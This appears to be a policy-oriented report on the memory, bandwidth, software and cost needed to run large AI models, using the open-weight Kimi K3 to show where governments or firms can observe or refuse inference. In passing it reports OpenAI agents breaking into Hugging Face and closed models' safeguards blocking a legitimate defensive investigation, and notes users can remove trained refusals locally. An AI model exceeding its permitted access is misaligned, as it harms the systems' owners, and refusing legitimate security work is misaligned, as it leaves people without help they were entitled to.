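# Hardware and software requirements as a control point for running AI models

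## What it takes to run a model, and where control can attach

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Current large models have billions or trillions of them. A developer sets the weights during training, a long computation over large amounts of text, and then stores them in files like any other data. To get an answer from the model, someone has to load the weights onto hardware with enough memory and computing power, using software that can execute the model. Engineers call this process inference.

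Inference therefore depends on things that particular companies or people make, own and sell. A chip maker can decline a sale, a cloud company can close an account, and a developer can keep its weights private. A control point is any place in the chain from weights to output where someone can observe, refuse or set conditions. How much control it gives depends on the model, how many people the model has to serve, and who owns the machine.

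### From stored weights to an answer

Suppose a lawyer gives a model a long contract and asks for a summary. Running the model starts with its weights, which are stored on a disk. The developer either keeps the weights on machines it controls and answers requests from there, or publishes them for download, which makes the model open-weight. The files can be very large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A model of that size needs well over a terabyte of memory even after quantization, according to *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, an analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which reduces quality somewhat.

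Next, a runtime, the software that loads a model and executes it on given hardware, copies the weights into memory. Software companies and open-source projects write runtimes, often on top of lower-level code from the chip maker. The memory usually sits beside an accelerator, a chip (most often a GPU) built for the arithmetic that AI models need. The largest models far exceed the memory of any single device (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*), so the operator has to split them across several chips with fast links between them. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters (the active parameters) to produce any one piece of text. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next piece may need a different part of the model and everything has to stay loaded.

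Once the model is in memory, the runtime splits the contract into tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and processes them all in one parallel pass. The chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast this phase, called prefill, can run. Prefill produces the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so that the runtime doesn't have to recompute them at every later step.

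Decode then produces the summary one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the weights from memory again and use them once, while much of its arithmetic capacity stands idle. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from its memory each second, limits decode. The chip also has to re-read the KV cache at each step, and with standard attention (the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones) the cache grows with the length of the text. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache outgrows the weights in some models with very long inputs. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, also identifies scheduling delays as a bottleneck, as well as slow links when the cache is on another machine. For these reasons, data centres often run prefill and decode on separate groups of machines. *HyPAIC* (2026), a design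 for running trillion-parameter models on a personal computer, explains that such a computer usually has to do both.

Chip and memory makers supply the hardware for both phases. A cloud company, the developer or the user owns it and pays for the electricity. At the end, the runtime turns the tokens back into text. If the lawyer is using somebody else's service, the operator can filter and log both the contract and the summary. On the lawyer's own computer, there is no filter or log unless the lawyer installs one.

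The memory, computing power, bandwidth and software that a given model needs are its running requirements, and they come at three levels:

- The minimum requirement is what it takes to get any output at all, however slowly.
- The usable requirement is what it takes to get output fast enough for one user's purpose. The lawyer might accept an overnight wait for one summary and find the same speed useless for a conversation.
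- The service requirement is what it takes to serve many users, or many automated agents, at once.

Running a popular service takes far more hardware than running a single copy of a model. The hardware can read the weights once for a batch of requests, but each request needs its own KV cache, so memory needs rise with the number of users. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) estimate that a single copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips and a popular service needs thousands.

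### Four ways of running a model

**Hosted access** means using a model on a provider's computers, through an account. The provider is usually the developer, and it can read what passes through. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case, and OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though some customers can arrange for less. A provider can also act on what it finds. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse, which was possible partly because Claude runs on systems that Anthropic oversees, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more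 vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Most developers rent their computers from a cloud company, which could close the developer's account.

When a model's weights are public, **a third-party host** can run the model and sell access to it. The host sees prompts and outputs much as a developer would, and it can turn customers away, though they can try another host. The developer sees none of this use and cannot shut it off. The Atlantic Council gives the example of Microsoft, which is considering running a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on its own cloud as a cheaper model for one of its assistants. The text would go to Microsoft's machines, not DeepSeek's.

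A user can also run open weights themselves on **rented machines**. The cloud company sees much less in this case. Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed providers and read their privacy policies to learn what they record. A provider knows who the customer claims to be, how they pay, what hardware they have booked and for how long, and how much power and network capacity the machines use. It typically cannot inspect the code or data, so it sees neither the prompts nor which model is running. It can easily shut down a whole account, but it cannot block one particular model without inspecting what the customer is running. Customers can fake some of the identity data, but the record of hardware and hours is very hard to falsify.

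Proposals about rented machines often use three terms. In a know-your-customer check, a provider verifies a customer's identity before or while serving them, as banks have done for decades. Confidential computing runs a workload in a hardware-protected area that even the machine's operator cannot read. Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware about which chip and which software are running. Confidential computing further limits what a provider can see, but attestation could let a customer prove a chosen fact about a workload without revealing the rest.

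The last arrangement is **local running**, on hardware that the user controls, such as a laptop or a company's own servers, so no prompt has to be sent elsewhere. The Atlantic Council notes that the measures Western governments took against DeepSeek in 2025 (a block in Italy, a German request for removal from app stores, bans on official devices in Australia) targeted an app that sends users' text to China. They do not affect a copy of the weights on a user's own machine. Local users can also remove a model's trained refusals, which can be useful for defense. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on closed ones had mistaken the work for an attack.

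| Arrangement | Who can see prompts and outputs | Who can cut off service |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The provider, usually the developer | The provider; also its cloud company, by closing the provider's account |
| Open weights, third-party host | The host | The host, though the user can move to another |
| Open weights, rented machines | The user; typically not the machines' owner | The machines' owner, for the whole account |
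| Local running | The user | Nobody at a distance; only someone who can take the hardware or its power |

The user can choose among all four options only if the weights are available. If the developer keeps the weights closed, everyone else is limited to the first row unless someone steals them.

### Four tests of a control point

A control point is useful to the extent that the controlled item is necessary, someone can observe and refuse its supply, and substitutes are costly. These tests condense an argument by Sastry and colleagues that computing power matters a great deal to what AI systems can do, and that governments can realistically govern it because hardware is detectable, excludable (an owner can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain. Data, algorithms and trained models have these properties to a lesser degree, mostly because copying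 them costs almost nothing.

Memory fully meets the first test, since no model can run without somewhere to put its weights. It does less well on the others. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind used in data-centre accelerators, is scarce, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency projection that the shortage that began in 2025 will last at least through the end of 2027. But ordinary computer memory and flash storage can also hold weights, and the *HyPAIC* design relies on flash. These substitutes are slower, which hurts a company with a million customers far more than a person with one question.

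Accelerators look like a stronger control point. GPUs bring in roughly 80 percent of accelerator revenue, according to an estimate that Patel and Singh cite, and one company, Nvidia, has most of the market. Large clusters draw megawatts of power and need big buildings. Whoever has the chips can exclude others, crudely, by disconnecting them. But these points apply to data centres, and a small or compressed model will run on hardware that people buy for other reasons. A seller also loses most of its power to refuse access once it sells a chip, unless the chip contains some means of later control.

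Runtimes are as necessary as memory, but they meet almost none of the other criteria for a good control point. They are software, several good ones are free, and a competent programmer can adapt one or write another. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Weights are unusual because their usefulness as a control point can change suddenly. While they stay on the developer's machines, they are perhaps the best control point, because one party holds them and can refuse anyone access, and the nearest substitute is a different and possibly weaker model. Once they are published or stolen, anyone with a copy can make more, and nobody can reliably refuse access again.

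### Why inference is harder to govern than training

Most thinking about control over AI hardware began with training, which is a convenient target. Heim and colleagues described a 2024 frontier training run as tens of thousands of accelerators working together at a fairly constant rate, with little outside network traffic. One company is responsible for such a run, and it happens before the model is released to the public.

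Inference has few of these features. A job can be small enough for one machine and finish in seconds, and a user can repeat it as often as needed. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) points out that inference also spreads across locations much more easily than training does, which weakens any scheme that relies on watching the largest data centres. Know-your-customer checks for training deal with a few big customers on long contracts. Ansari notes that checks for inference would have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs, and that monitoring each query intrudes on privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that most hardware mechanisms were designed for training. Cloud companies can currently distinguish training from inference by their patterns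 of activity, but the paper warns that this difference may fade.

Newer models, however, often give better answers when they spend more computation on each question, and someone who needs a great deal of it may have to rent hardware. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) identifies renting as a possible point for know-your-customer checks. Ord makes the related point that open or stolen weights are worth less to a holder who cannot afford to run them at length. Both arguments concern heavy use, so they offer little help in controlling someone who needs a few good answers from a model that runs on hardware they already own.

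Rules based on computing power have mostly counted training. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Ansari finds that neither addresses inference. As a partial exception, the European Commission's guidelines (2025) count inference used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples. Computation used to answer users after release does not count toward the total, although Ord estimates that a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if given ten thousand times the usual inference. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, regardless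 of its training total. According to Ord, including inference in the threshold would be awkward because the existing approach regulates "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and the amount of inference depends on how a model is used.

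## Working out what a model needs

Estimating what a model needs to run takes only a few published numbers and some multiplication and division. Developers of open-weight models usually give these numbers in a model card, the documentation page that comes with the weights. The estimates are rough, but they are accurate enough to distinguish a model that fits on a laptop from one that needs a data centre, and they often show when a reported figure can't be right.

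### Memory for the weights

The weights come first, since nothing runs without them:

> weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Multiplying a model's parameter count by the bits per parameter and dividing by 8 gives the size of its weights in bytes. Developers have usually published weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters, so at 16 bits it takes 60 GB. Reports put it at over 55 GB, probably because many programs count in gibibytes, which are about 7 percent larger than gigabytes, but label them GB. At 4 bits, the calculated size is 15 GB. The reported figure is under 20 GB, and some excess is normal because 4-bit files usually keep a few sensitive parts at higher precision. The largest consumer graphics cards have 32 GB of memory, according to the hosting company Featherless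 AI, so the 4-bit version fits on one card but the 16-bit version doesn't.

Kimi K3's size is harder to estimate. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would need 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Moonshot released it in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, but the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026) reports that the weights occupy 1.56 TB on disk, because Moonshot left some parts at higher precision. According to SGLang, an open-source runtime project, only the routed experts are in 4-bit form. These are the sub-networks from which a mixture-of-experts model picks a few for each token. The attention weights, the routers that choose the experts, and the shared experts that run on every token all use more bits.

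The published size can be checked against the dimensions in the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. K3 has 92 layers with 896 selectable experts each. An expert of this type normally has three matrices, here 3,584 by 3,072, or about 33 million parameters. The selectable experts therefore have about 2.72 trillion parameters in total. MXFP4 uses 4 bits per parameter plus a scaling factor for every 32, which brings the average to 4.25 bits, so the experts take about 1.45 TB. The remaining parameters, roughly 55 billion, take another 0.11 TB at 16 bits each. The total is 1.56 TB, which matches the published size.

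The most common sizing mistake is to put only the active parameters into the formula. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for any one token, which at 4 bits take up 52 GB and would fit on a single data-centre chip. The real figure is thirty times larger because, as Yotta Labs also points out, all the experts have to stay in memory for the model to run at normal speed. Somebody willing to wait can leave most experts on a disk and load them when the router selects them, which is how K3 has run on some very small machines.

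### Memory for the KV cache

The second quantity is the KV cache. For each token, each layer with standard attention stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each of its key-value heads (parallel units that each store their own keys and values). This gives:

> cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

In a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, to the key-value cache. At 131,072 tokens, a common maximum length, the cache takes about 43 GB.

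The weights of this model take 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits, so with a long document the cache can be larger than the compressed weights. A buyer who forgot the cache might choose a 48 GB card for the 4-bit version. The model would load and answer short questions but run out of memory at about 40,000 tokens. Ten users with full-length documents need 430 GB for their caches alone. Storing the cache at 1 byte per number halves its size, as in the setup that the runtime project vLLM published for K3.

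The formula assumes standard attention, but recent models increasingly use other kinds. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers use what Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary however long the text gets. The other 24 layers store keys and values in compressed form. Earlier DeepSeek models that used this kind of compression stored 576 numbers per token in each layer. If K3 stores the same number at 2 bytes each, these 24 layers need about 29 GB for a text of a million tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model would need about 344 GB for a text of that length, although K3 has forty times as many parameters.

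According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the fixed-size summary in one layer takes about as much memory as the compressed cache of a few thousand tokens. K3 therefore uses more memory for a short question than you would estimate from its 24 ordinary layers alone.

### Arithmetic and speed

Running a token through a model takes about two operations for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition:

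> operations per token = 2 × active parameters

K3 needs 208 billion operations per token. A current data-centre accelerator can do about a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic alone would allow thousands of tokens a second on one chip. This limit matters during prefill. A prompt of 100,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^16 operations, which at full speed would take one such chip about 21 seconds and eight chips under 3 seconds. Actual times are longer because attention adds arithmetic that grows with the length of the text, and no runtime keeps the chips fully busy.

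During decode, memory bandwidth sets the limit instead. For a single user:

> tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

If Muse Glimmer uses all its parameters for each token, which is the slowest case, the chip must read 15 GB per token at 4 bits. A graphics card that reads 1,000 GB a second can then produce at most about 65 tokens a second, and a laptop that reads 100 GB a second can produce fewer than 7. Quantization therefore increases speed as well as reducing memory use, since the same devices would be four times slower at 16 bits even if they had enough memory.

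As Moonshot released it, K3 has to read about 137 GB of weights per token. The 16 chosen experts in each layer account for about 26 GB of this, and the 55 billion parameters that every token uses, stored at 16 bits, account for about 111 GB. A server with 576 GB/s of ordinary memory bandwidth can therefore reach at most about 4 tokens a second. Featherless AI estimates a limit of about 11 for the same server because it uses the commonly cited figure of 52 GB per token, which assumes that all 104 billion active parameters are at 4 bits. A user can match or exceed Featherless's estimate by also compressing the parameters that every token uses.

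Real systems stay well below the bandwidth limit. Eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips can together read about 64 TB a second, enough for about 470 tokens a second from K3, but vLLM measured only 111. Doubling the hardware to sixteen chips made one user's output only 6 percent faster, at 118 tokens a second. The chips have to exchange partial results many times for each token, and each small program that runs on them takes time to start. Adding chips provides more memory and lets a system serve more people, but it does little to speed up one conversation.

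Speculative decoding partly overcomes this limit. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. vLLM found that K3 advanced about 4.7 tokens per pass on coding and similar predictable text, and 2.6 on creative writing. The speed for one user rose from 118 to 370 tokens a second on sixteen chips. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, reports a similar gain, from about 113 to about 423. The large model still determines which tokens are kept, so output quality should not fall.

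### Why many users cost less per person

Batching uses the arithmetic capacity that sits idle when one person runs a large model. The runtime processes the next step of many conversations together, so it reads each weight from memory once for all of them. Adding a conversation adds little time per step until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. For an ordinary dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 16-bit weights, that happens when the number of conversations roughly equals the chip's operations per second divided by its bandwidth in bytes per second. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second and reads 3.35 TB a second, so its threshold is about 300 conversations. With long documents, though, the conversations' caches usually fill the memory before the batch gets that large.

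Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches to get the same benefit. Two users of K3 will mostly need different experts, so the chips have to read both sets. If the choices were random, 64 users would use about two thirds of the experts in each layer at every step. The chips would read about 1.1 TB, or 17 GB per user, compared with 137 GB for a single user. With a thousand users, every expert would be in use, each by about 18 users on average, and the chips would read less than 2 GB per user.

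Tests on K3 show that each chip produces far more tokens when it serves many users at once. One user on eight chips gets about 14 tokens a second per chip. LMSYS reports 2,633 tokens a second per chip when it runs prefill and decode on separate groups of machines. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* reports 1,622 per chip for AMD's accelerator, with each user getting 50 tokens a second. These figures need some caution because testers use different prompts and may differ in whether they count input tokens. SemiAnalysis also lists a fastest time per token of 0.0 milliseconds, which cannot be literally true. Even if the real gain were a fifth of what these figures suggest, a busy service would still get more than twenty times as many tokens from each chip as a single user does.

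Providers save further computation when requests begin with the same text, because the runtime can keep the cache for that text and skip its prefill. Programming agents, for example, resend the whole conversation at every step. Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that over 90 percent of the input in coding work on its own service comes from such a cache. Someone running K3 alone can also reuse the cache from their own conversation, but has no other users to share one with.

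### Kimi K3's minimum, usable and service requirements

Moonshot's launch post recommends running K3 on "supernode configurations with 64 or more accelerators", meaning groups of chips with very fast links between them. News reports sometimes present this as a requirement, but Moonshot recommends it for efficiency, saying that inference works better when more chips can exchange data quickly. With 64 chips, each holds only about 23 GB of the selectable experts, instead of 181 GB with eight, which leaves more memory for caches to serve more users. The copy of the model card on Dell's Hugging Face page doesn't include this recommendation, and it lists a Dell server with B300 chips as compatible.

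The smallest setups that vLLM supports for serving the model are eight Nvidia B300 or GB300 chips, eight AMD MI355X chips, or sixteen of Nvidia's older B200 chips. The B200 setup needs twice as many chips because eight B200s have about 1.5 TB of memory, slightly less than the model's weights take. A B300 or an MI355X has 288 GB, so eight have about 2.3 TB.

One such machine can support a small service. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the small hosting company Umans AI, describes tests on a machine with eight B300 chips. It could accept 16 new prompts of 8,000 tokens at once and still produce output at 37.7 tokens a second, above the company's minimum of 32. A provider that copied this machine would need 5,000 chips to handle 10,000 such requests at the same moment. Larger groups of chips can handle the same load with fewer chips in total, which is why Moonshot recommends them.

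How fast a model must run to be usable depends on the user. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) use two thresholds for running models locally: a first token within 30 seconds, and at least 20 tokens a second after that. They report that local setups usually miss the first threshold when the prompt exceeds about 12,000 tokens. Their own system meets cloud-level targets by dividing the work between a server's two processors and consumer graphics cards.

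For K3, this division cuts the data that the server's own memory has to supply for each token from 137 GB to 26 GB. At 20 tokens a second, the machine has 50 milliseconds for each token. Reading all 137 GB in that time would take 2.7 TB/s of bandwidth, nearly five times what the server in Featherless's example has. If graphics cards hold the always-used part, that server can read the 26 GB of experts from its own memory in 45 milliseconds. The graphics cards need more than the remaining 5 milliseconds for their share, so this server would just miss the threshold, and one with twice the bandwidth might meet it. It would also need about 1.5 TB of ordinary memory, or less with a more compressed version.

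Hobbyists have built something like this from old parts. Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* describes a machine that ran a version of K3 compressed to 865 GB. Its two graphics cards had 48 GB of memory in total, enough for the always-used parts and the cache but only about 5 percent of the model's size. The experts were stored in Optane, a discontinued Intel memory that is slower than ordinary RAM. Moving almost half the model into ordinary RAM raised the machine's output from 2.20 to 3.11 tokens a second, a 41 percent gain that came entirely from faster reading.

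This machine fails both of Wang and colleagues' thresholds. It processes prompts at 16.8 tokens a second, so a 12,000-token prompt takes about 12 minutes before the first word appears. But it would suit the lawyer who can wait overnight for a summary. It takes about 50 minutes to read a 50,000-token contract and another 54 to write 10,000 tokens of output. That output figure allows for the reasoning K3 always writes out before it answers, which is long, according to vLLM.

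**Minimum.** An earlier Tom's Hardware article describes the same machine before the builder added the graphics cards, when it produced 0.85 tokens a second from a more heavily compressed version of the model. The Optane modules ran so hot that the builder pointed two blower fans at them.

A developer reportedly ran K3 on even less hardware, one CPU with 8 GB of RAM, at more than 30 seconds a token. A machine that small can keep almost none of the model in memory, so it has to read the active parameters from disk again for every token. If they were all at 4 bits, that would be 52 GB per token, which would take at least 7 seconds on a fast disk that reads 7 GB a second. With the weights as released, it is 137 GB, which takes about 20 seconds. The reported time of over 30 seconds is plausible for a somewhat slower disk, or for a fast one if calculation adds some time.

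The project page of WARP, a free program that runs K3 on ordinary computers without a GPU, lists a higher minimum of 29.19 GB of RAM for a text of about 4,000 tokens, and recommends 64 GB of RAM and about 1 TB of fast disk space. The minimum is close to the roughly 28 GB that K3's 55 billion always-used parameters would take at 4 bits each, which suggests that WARP keeps those parameters in memory and reads only the experts from disk. This method, often called streaming experts, also works with other models. Willison (2026) describes people using it in March to run a trillion-parameter model on a MacBook with 96 GB of memory, and a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second.

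WARP can also process images. It divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 256 positions. Each position passes through the model like a token and takes about 2.8 seconds in WARP's measurements, so one picture takes about 12 minutes.

| Setup for K3 | Tokens per second, one user | Time for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One CPU, 8 GB of RAM, weights on disk (reported) | about 0.03 | 3.5 days |
| Server CPU and Optane memory, "1-bit" version | 0.85 | 3.3 hours |
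| The same kind of memory, part of the model in RAM, two graphics cards, "2-bit" version | 3.11 | 54 minutes |
| Eight GB300 chips, weights as released | 111 | 90 seconds |
| Sixteen GB300 chips with speculative decoding | 370 | 27 seconds |

The claims that K3 "needs" 64 accelerators and that it runs on a single CPU can therefore both be accurate, because they concern different levels. Who could misuse a model depends largely on how many tokens the misuse takes. The slower machines in the table can produce a single answer of a few thousand tokens. An automated attack that needs ten million tokens would take about 37 days at 3.11 tokens a second and more than nine years on the machine with 8 GB of RAM, but only about a day on eight GB300 chips.

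### What quantization costs in quality

The slower machines in the table also run a worse model. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, and the rounding errors grow as the number of bits falls. How much this matters depends partly on how the developer trained the model. Moonshot simulated 4-bit weights during the later stages of K3's training (quantization-aware training), so the model learned to work with the rounding. K3's benchmark scores are for the 4-bit version, so a user who runs the released files loses no quality relative to those scores. Anyone who compresses the files further is starting from weights that have already been reduced to 4 bits.

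Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, has published sizes and scores for two versions of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The scores are for top-1 accuracy, which usually means how often the compressed model's first choice for the next token matches the original's. The 2-bit version takes 861 GB and scores about 90 percent, and the 1-bit version takes 594 GB and scores about 79 percent. The files actually average about 2.5 and 1.7 bits per parameter, because Unsloth keeps the more sensitive parts at higher precision. For the 1-bit version, the formula would therefore give 350 GB, which is almost 250 GB too low.

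It is hard to tell how much ability a model loses when it chooses a different token one time in ten, or one in five. Many of the changed tokens will be harmless, such as synonyms. But in a computer program or a chain of reasoning, one wrong token can spoil everything after it, and K3 usually writes thousands of tokens before it answers. Featherless AI considers the 2-bit version the smallest that still behaves like K3, and reports that the 1-bit versions are noticeably worse at writing code and calling tools (sending correctly formatted commands to other software). Featherless sells hosted access to K3, so it benefits if people find running the model locally unattractive. Unsloth has the opposite interest, but both agree that the loss becomes much larger somewhere between 2 bits and 1.

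Wang and colleagues list quantized models as one way that running models locally falls short of the cloud, along with distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one) and models with altered routing. A risk assessor should test the compressed version as a separate model. A benchmark score for the full K3 is an upper estimate of what the 594 GB version can do, and the assessor can't tell from the file size how much lower the real score is.

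Smaller model files do not always run proportionally faster. Without graphics cards, the Optane machine produced 0.85 tokens a second at 1 bit and 0.75 at 3 bits. If reading memory had been the only limit, the 3-bit version should have been much slower. Unpacking heavily compressed weights also takes arithmetic, for which a CPU has limited capacity, and the builder had not yet tuned the machine.

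### Software as a requirement

Even with enough memory and bandwidth, a chip needs software that can run the model on it. This software has several layers. The driver lets the operating system use the chip. Kernels are small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices or computing attention. The runtime calls the kernels in the right order, manages the memory and handles requests. Engineers often write the fastest kernels for one family of chips, for example in Nvidia's CUDA language, and these will not run on another maker's hardware.

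A model with a familiar structure can run on existing software within hours of its release. K3's structure is unfamiliar, and before its release vLLM (2026) listed what each new part needs. The mix of two attention types needs two kinds of cache that stay synchronized. Another new component, which lets later layers use the results of earlier ones, needs its own kernels, and the 4-bit experts need a fast path that supports K3's unusual activation function. The prompt format is also new. Most models come with a text template for arranging a conversation, but K3 uses a short program to build the sequence of tokens directly. A runtime that gets this wrong may produce poor answers without any error message.

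vLLM supported K3 on the day the weights came out, 27 July 2026, but it had help that not every model's users can expect. Moonshot shared the architecture in advance and contributed code for the cache, and Nvidia and AMD engineers worked on the kernels. Somebody who had stolen the weights of a closed model with an equally unusual design would have to do this work alone, perhaps without a description of the architecture.

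Support on the first day was also incomplete. vLLM worked only through ready-made software packages because several components it relied on had not yet had a normal release. It turned off the reuse of earlier prompts by default for K3, and its developers warned that the model sometimes produced tool commands that vLLM could not read. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the setup guide for the other main runtime, marked only two configurations as verified, both on eight B300 chips, and SGLang's developers had not re-measured accuracy on either. vLLM's developers had re-measured it, and their score of 93.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, is close to the 93.5 percent that Moonshot reports.

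Having enough memory for a model does not guarantee that it will run. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes trying to run K3 on sixteen H200s, an older Nvidia chip. Together the chips had about 2.3 TB of memory, which was plenty for K3. The user reports that vLLM failed because of a memory bug in how it loaded the weights on this hardware, while SGLang worked with a substitute kernel for the experts. The user also notes that most official instructions assumed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

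Settings also affect how well a machine runs a model. Umans AI found that its B300 machine sometimes stopped for about 22 seconds in the middle of an answer while it processed other people's prompts. Turning on a setting that mixes prompt processing with answer generation in small pieces cut the longest pause to 1.26 seconds on the same hardware.

Ports to other makers' chips have advanced. vLLM supported AMD's MI355X at launch, with more tuning still to come, and within a month SemiAnalysis had results from eight configurations on that chip, using vLLM and a second runtime. For several of K3's operations, vLLM has both a fast CUDA kernel for Blackwell chips and a slower portable one in Triton, a language that works on several makers' hardware. The fast kernels help, but each adds only a little speed. Three of the improvements vLLM describes made K3 about 6, 7 to 8, and 10 percent faster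 for a single user. A patient user might not notice if all of them were lost, though the loss would cost a competitive service money.

Few programmers have the skill to write kernels, but AI models are starting to do this work. Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 handled most of its team's kernel optimization late in the model's development. The company also gave K3 up to 24 hours to rewrite and speed up kernels on an unnamed alternative vendor's chips, and found it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both findings come from Moonshot itself. If they hold up elsewhere, a shortage of kernel programmers will protect Nvidia's position less than it has so far.

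The minimum software requirements are already very low. WARP needs a standard C compiler and a Mac, Linux or Windows computer. Its CPU version uses neither CUDA nor any other outside library, so a user who accepts a few seconds per token does not depend on Nvidia's software.

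## Finding out who can meet the requirement

To find out who can run a model, an assessor has to identify who already owns enough hardware and who else could get it by buying, renting or combining machines. The answer depends on whether someone wants to generate a few pages of text or run a service for thousands of users.

### What each level of hardware can run

The table below treats 10 tokens a second for one user as usable, because Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* puts normal reading speed at five to 10 tokens a second. The table also assumes weights stored at about 4 bits each and held entirely in the machine's fast memory.

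| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Price, late 2026 | Largest open-weight model at usable speed | Typical owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | about 100 GB/s | roughly $1,000 | About 8 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B | Students, office workers |
| Gaming PC with an RTX 5090 | 32 GB on the card | about 1,800 GB/s | $9,000–10,000 | About 30 billion, such as Muse Glimmer | Wealthy gamers, developers |
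| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | $5,899 | About 120 billion, such as gpt-oss-120b | Developers, small firms |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $22,299 | About 700 billion (calculated) | Companies, research groups, a few hobbyists |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 27 TB/s | $200,000–320,000 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion (calculated) | Universities, companies |
| Server with eight B300s | 2.3 TB | 64 TB/s | $330,000–560,000 (calculated) | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | Model hosts, larger companies |
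| GB300 NVL72 rack, 72 chips | about 20 TB | 576 TB/s | $3–5 million | Kimi K3, for many users | Cloud companies, AI developers |
| Data centre with 70 such racks | about 1,400 TB | 40,000 TB/s | about $400 million | Kimi K3, for 10,000 or more requests at once | The largest cloud companies and AI developers |

Some of these prices are more reliable than others. The gaming PC's price comes from shop listings in TechRadar's *Lenovo and HP run out of RTX 5090 gaming desktops*, and the smaller Mac's from Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*. The H100 server's price comes from GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026). GMI Cloud rents out GPUs, so it gains if buying looks expensive. For the rack, IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, cites one estimate of $3 million to $4 million and another of about $5 million, or $5.7 million with installation.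 The B300 server's price is 8/72 of the rack's, and the laptop's is a round figure. The two Macs' bandwidth figures come from Apple's *Mac Studio* page.

A cheaper computer can sometimes hold a larger model. The 128 GB Mac costs less than the gaming PC and can hold a model four times as large, although the gaming card reads its memory about three times as fast. According to the Atlantic Council, more than thirty laptops with a new Nvidia chip and up to 128 GB of memory were due to ship in autumn 2026.

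A model can fit in memory and still be too slow. Engadget reports that the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer with 128 GB of memory, produces 38 tokens a second from an 8-billion-parameter model and only 4.42 from a 70-billion-parameter one. The model files take 4.9 GB and 43 GB, and the machine reads the whole file for each token, so in both cases it reads about 190 GB a second. A mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters can be faster than the 70-billion-parameter model on the same machine because it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

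The models in the upper rows of the table are weaker but still useful. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B, which fits on the gaming card, scored 42 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting had the same score, and the best hosted models scored 57.

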